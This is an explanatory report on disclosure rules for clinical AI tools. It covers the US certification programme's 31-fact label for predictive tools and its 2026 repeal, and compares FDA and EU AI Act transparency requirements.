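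The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme. Software makers join voluntarily, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. A rule for certified software therefore affects most US hospitals and office-based physicians.

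### The 31 facts

The rule calls the facts "source attributes", and ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists them in nine groups. Many people call the whole set a model card or a nutrition label. Suppose a developer supplies an alert that warns staff when a patient's blood tests and vital signs suggest a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The entries on the right are invented.

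| Group | Facts | What the developer of a sepsis alert might write |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built it and who paid; it predicts a risk from 0 to 100% |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards; informs their judgement |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for children; misses more cases in patients with weak immune systems |
| Development data | 4 | Adult stays of at least a day at six city hospitals; uses age and sex; few rural patients |
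| Fairness process | 2 | Compared missed cases by race and sex, then adjusted the training |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested it at two other hospitals; who their patients were |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the original data and elsewhere; any effect on deaths |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often anyone rechecks it, and its results at the hospital using it |
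| Updates | 2 | Retrained once a year; how often the developer corrects problems |

A developer could mark 11 of the 31 facts as unavailable: all four on external validation, the three performance facts that depend on outside data or patients' outcomes, the two results from the hospital's own data, and both facts about updates. A developer who had tested a tool only on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data could therefore comply in full.

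The facts missing from a sepsis alert's label could be the most important ones. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested an alert from Epic, the largest US maker of hospital record software, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts during 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic later overhauled the tool. If the label had existed when hospitals bought the alert, it could have shown Epic's good results and listed the outside tests as "not available". Buyers who understood why outside testing matters would have taken that as a warning, but others might have noticed only the good results.

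The label also omitted some of the developer's value judgements. The 31 facts did not include the threshold at which the tool raised an alert, or how much worse the developer considered a missed case than a false alarm. The value labels researchers have proposed for language models would come closer to disclosing such choices. Developers had to describe the tool's output, but a phrase such as "a risk score from 0 to 100" could satisfy a careless reader without revealing whether the score predicted illness or cost.

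### Who could see the label

The software had to show the label only to "a limited set of identified users", such as members of a hospital's AI committee. Patients had no right to see it. Developers also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks, including those to fairness, safety and privacy. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they had to publish a summary of this work online, and ONC could request the detailed records.

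The rule had a large gap. It covered only tools that the software maker supplied as part of its certified product, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. ONC had proposed covering every predictive tool that connected to the software, but narrowed the rule after objections. If a hospital built its own sepsis alert or bought one elsewhere, the record software had to include fields for the same facts, but nobody had to fill them in.

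The AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, opposed repeal, arguing that an injured patient would be unable to find out why her doctors had followed or ignored a tool. This overstates what the label could do, since it described the tool in general and did not record doctors' reasoning about a particular patient. But a lawyer suing a hospital could have demanded the label as evidence that staff knew, or should have known, that the tool was unsuitable for that patient.

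### Whether anyone used it

When ONC proposed the repeal, it wrote that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of the facts. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes this in a letter opposing the repeal. The medical informatics association AMIA (2026) asked how ONC had looked for such evidence and what monitoring it had done. That was a fair question, because developers didn't have to have the label ready until the end of 2024, and ONC was judging it on less than a year of use.

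The evidence that hospitals used the label is mostly testimony. The American Hospital Association (2026) told ONC that hospitals described the label as one of the few transparency standards that helped them choose and install AI tools. A guide to AI governance at academic hospitals, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, made the 31 facts a required item on the checklist for new clinical tools. Neither source reports how many hospitals rejected or changed a tool because of what they read.

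Surveys show that people want this information, but that is only weak evidence that they use it. In an American Medical Association survey that AMIA cites, 78% of physicians said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% wanted performance and validation data. AMIA's physician members said they might not always open the information but would distrust a tool that lacked it. The label might therefore have reassured doctors who never read it, and that reassurance helps only if someone competent has read it for them.

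There is little systematic evidence on how fully developers completed the labels. Before the rule, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 Epic models with 15 published guidelines on what developers should report. The documents contained a median of 39% of the recommended items and often lacked information about fairness and reliability. A mandatory list probably made disclosure more complete, but many of the same gaps could remain because 11 of the facts were optional.

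### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven others, including the one that contained the label. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removed only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC kept its privacy and security requirements, as the American Hospital Association had asked, but abolished the label and the risk-management duty. The rule takes effect on December 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

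According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC adds in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

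Most commenters opposed removing the label, and several answered that bedside clinicians had never been its main readers. AMIA said that hospitals' AI committees use such information to evaluate products and then advise staff on how to use them. A nurse who receives an alert at 3 a.m. has no time to study the training data, just as she has no time to read the trials behind a drug, so she relies on colleagues who have done so. The label could be useful without anyone opening it at the bedside if those colleagues read it once before buying the tool.

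RSNA (2026), a radiologists' society, gave more support to ONC's objection about usefulness. It agreed that the required format burdened developers without telling users what they needed to know. RSNA wanted a shorter list covering the tool's role, its users and workflow, which patients it suits, and when it is known to fail. Much of this was already among the 31 facts, so RSNA's criticism was a reason to shorten the label and put the known failures first. The society still wanted developers to publish model cards.

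Software makers also complained that the rule applied to them and not to technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme. This was unfair, and it could have pushed hospitals towards tools with less documentation. RSNA agreed with the complaint but concluded that transparency should apply equally to AI throughout healthcare. ONC's authority over certification did not cover all healthcare AI, so it could remove the inequality only by lowering the standard for certified products.

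### What the repeal saves

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion. The figure represents $108.1 million a year for ever, with later years counting for less. At the 7% discount rate ONC used, the total is roughly

$108.1 million / 0.07 = $1.54 billion.

This saving comes from the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, so the label accounts for only part of it. AMIA also pointed out that developers had already paid to build the system, and that the remaining cost was mostly for maintaining the tools, which should be done anyway.

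Hospitals may have to spend more to replace the information they lose. Divided among the American Hospital Association's nearly 5,000 members, the annual saving from the whole rule is about $22,000 each. If each member spent that much a year on staff and legal time to obtain and check the missing information, it would cancel the entire saving. A much smaller cost would cancel the part that came from removing the label. Nobody has measured what hospitals would spend, but an estimate that counts only developers' expenses is incomplete.

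The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* similarly argues that the repeal moves the work to buyers, who must now devise their own checks for each product. Its author runs a company and may have a commercial interest in AI governance, but the point does not depend on that. If a thousand hospitals ask about a tool separately, they will repeat much of the work that its developer could do once by describing it for all of them.

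Developers may continue to disclose some of this information voluntarily. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, offers a template called the *Applied Model Card*, and the California Department of Justice reports that 36 health systems have used the coalition's cards. The Radiological Society of North America has a website where developers can publish cards for imaging tools. Careful developers can use voluntary cards to promote their work, but a developer whose tool performs poorly for some patients has the most reason not to publish one.

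### What US law still requires

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC cited comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools for patient care use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. But they may not know a tool's inputs. The label listed many of them, so its repeal makes the nondiscrimination rule harder to follow, as California points out in its letter.

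A tool can also discriminate without any of those inputs, as the care-management score did. The general ban on discrimination would still cover it, but a hospital that checked only for those inputs would miss the problem.

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, but much of the software hospitals use does not count as one, including many tools that advise doctors and let them check the reasoning. AMIA notes that the agency's 2026 guidance narrowed its oversight further. Some sepsis alerts are devices, but others have reached hospitals without FDA review, so a hospital cannot assume that a regulator has examined the one it uses.

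Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or similar content, to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there was, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data. Anyone can read it, unlike the federal label. But the law does not cover a sepsis alert that only calculates a risk, and it does not require developers to describe which groups of patients are missing from the data or to report how well the model works for them.

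Other California laws regulate conduct directly. One that took effect in 2025 prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary unless a qualified clinician makes the decision. The attorney general has also warned that using past insurance claims to decide who gets extra services may be illegal if it disadvantages groups that have had poor access to care. The care-management score closely fits that description. A patient harmed by such a practice may have a legal claim even if she never learns what data the developer used, though knowing would make the claim easier to prove.

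### What device makers publish

FDA review is an imperfect substitute for the label because the agency's public documents usually lack similar information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 items, such as the source and size of the training data and the demographics of the patients. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. About 7% of the summaries gave the source of the training data, 9% gave its size and 24% gave any demographic information. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021.

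Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the patient demographics in documents for 692 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and fewer than 1% reported anything about their income or education. More than four-fifths did not give the patients' ages, so a hospital that mainly treats older people could not tell from most of them whether the device was tested on older patients.

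Public documentation for European products was not much better. Fehr and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire on trustworthy AI to assess the public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. The products scored between 6% and 61% of the available points, with a median of 29%. Most of the documents contained almost no information about consent, training data or the products' limitations.

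All three studies measured what the public could read, which may be much less than companies gave to regulators. A device with a low score may therefore still be safe and have been tested on minority patients. But outsiders must take the regulator's judgement on trust, and a hospital choosing between two authorised devices often cannot compare them on fairness. The US label required developers to give hospitals some of the missing information, including for FDA-reviewed devices that came as part of certified record software.

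### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for training data as well as for disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include most AI medical devices that need outside certification, as well as systems used to triage emergency patients, to help public bodies decide who may receive healthcare services, and to price health insurance.

Developers of high-risk systems must train and test them on data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. The developers of Watson for Oncology, which was trained in New York and sold in Asia, would have struggled to meet the last requirement.

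The developer must then give each hospital instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data. These requirements resemble the US label, although "where appropriate" leaves more to the developer's judgement than the label's list of 31 facts does.

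The most revealing document is the technical file, which must describe where the training data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and what the system is "designed to optimise for". What a system optimises for is close to its target, the quantity it is trained to predict, which was cost in the care-management score. But the file goes to regulators and the organisations that certify products, and hospitals and patients have no general right to see it.

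Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess the effect on people's rights before they use most of the systems on the high-risk list. They must describe who could be harmed, how humans will supervise the system and how people can complain. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

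Neither the assessment nor this right to an explanation applies to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Under the Act, patients could demand an explanation if they were refused a public health service on the advice of software, but not if a scan-reading device missed their cancer. EU data protection law offers a similar right when a computer makes a decision alone, but this rarely helps when a doctor has made the final diagnosis. Automated vehicles are almost entirely outside the Act. EU lawmakers left them to vehicle-approval rules, and officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those rules.

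Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties. Since August 2025, they have had to publish a summary of the training content of new models. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets and the websites from which they took the most text, and to say whether they used customers' data or text written by other AI models. The summary is most useful to copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. A doctor could learn from it that a model was trained on text from a particular medical website, but not how this affects the model's advice.

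In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk duties, most of which had been due to start that August. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The table gives the revised dates.

| Information | Who can see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Everyone | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
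| Register entry giving a listed system's purpose, inputs and basic logic | Everyone, with exceptions such as policing | December 2027 |
| Summary of a public body's rights assessment | Everyone, through the same register | December 2027 |
| Explanation of one decision | The person affected, on request | December 2027 |
| Instructions on accuracy, risks and groups | The hospital or other user | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for medical devices |
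| Technical file on training data and design | Regulators and certifying organisations | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for medical devices |

Many systems on sale before these dates will be exempt from the duties unless their developers change the design significantly. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the same category as vehicles, so that the high-risk duties would apply to them only through changes to medical-device law. If lawmakers accept this, the EU will have postponed its requirements for medical AI and then removed most of their direct force, soon after the United States repealed its own.

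### From disclosure to accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. By this definition, disclosure rules do not make developers accountable by themselves, though their supporters tend to assume they do. Somebody must also understand what is published, have a standard to judge it by and have the power to act on that judgement.

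To judge a predictive tool from its label, a buyer needs to understand the terms and know how common the condition is at their own hospital. Suppose a sepsis alert's label truthfully reports that the alert catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 8% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients would produce 64 correct alerts and 92 false ones, so about two alerts in five would be right. Where only 2% develop sepsis, there would be 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one in seven would be right. Staff at the second hospital might soon start ignoring the alert.

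Many hospitals do not evaluate the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that many small hospitals lack the technical or legal expertise to assess a seller's claims. A label helps these hospitals less than large ones, but without it they have to rely even more on the seller. Many of the hospitals that California's attorney general began questioning in 2022 already relied on sellers.

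A standard matters because a developer can honestly report poor performance and still sell the product. The US rule required developers to report fairness but did not specify a measure or a minimum result. Fairness measures can conflict, so a developer could choose the one on which its tool looked best. The STANDING Together recommendations also set no minimum result. The EU does set a standard that regulators can enforce, by requiring "sufficiently representative" data, but someone must still decide how many rural or elderly patients are enough.

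Restaurant hygiene grades are a simpler form of disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Ho and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and attributed the fall in illness to the end of an unrelated salmonella outbreak. Even the health effect of a single letter that any customer can understand is disputed, so giving a hospital committee 31 facts is unlikely to make patients much safer by itself.

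Diners can also avoid a restaurant with a C grade, but an unconscious patient with sepsis cannot choose another hospital's software. Her hospital may have little choice either, because 79% of the hospitals that used predictive models in Nong and colleagues' study got them from the company that made their record software, and replacing that software can take years. A committee that disliked a model's label could switch off its alert, but it could rarely force the developer to retrain the model.

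Even an expert and powerful reader of the label may miss a harm, because harm can come from how an organisation uses a tool. California's letter describes software at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could book two people for the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients were more likely to arrive and find another patient booked into their slot, perhaps because earlier trouble with transport or work had made them miss a visit. A full description of the training data might have led someone to expect the software to flag these patients more often. But the clinics made their own value judgement when they chose to double-book rather than send a reminder or offer a lift, and the label would not have shown that choice.

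Disclosure can still change developers' behaviour before anyone reads the result. A developer who must report accuracy for women and men separately has to measure it, and may fix a large gap to avoid publishing it. ONC overlooked this effect when it complained that nobody had opened the labels. Disclosure also produces written claims that authorities can test. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with a healthcare AI company accused of exaggerating its product's accuracy to hospitals. There is little direct evidence that the US label improved any tool in this way, but ONC ended it before anyone could have measured the effect properly.

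Nonalgorithmic advises that, after December 28, hospitals write the 31 facts into their contracts and require a new set whenever the developer updates a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, because losing its business would be expensive for the supplier. A rural hospital with one practical supplier and no AI specialist may have to take whatever the supplier offers. Training data also often includes few rural patients, so rural hospitals may need this information most.
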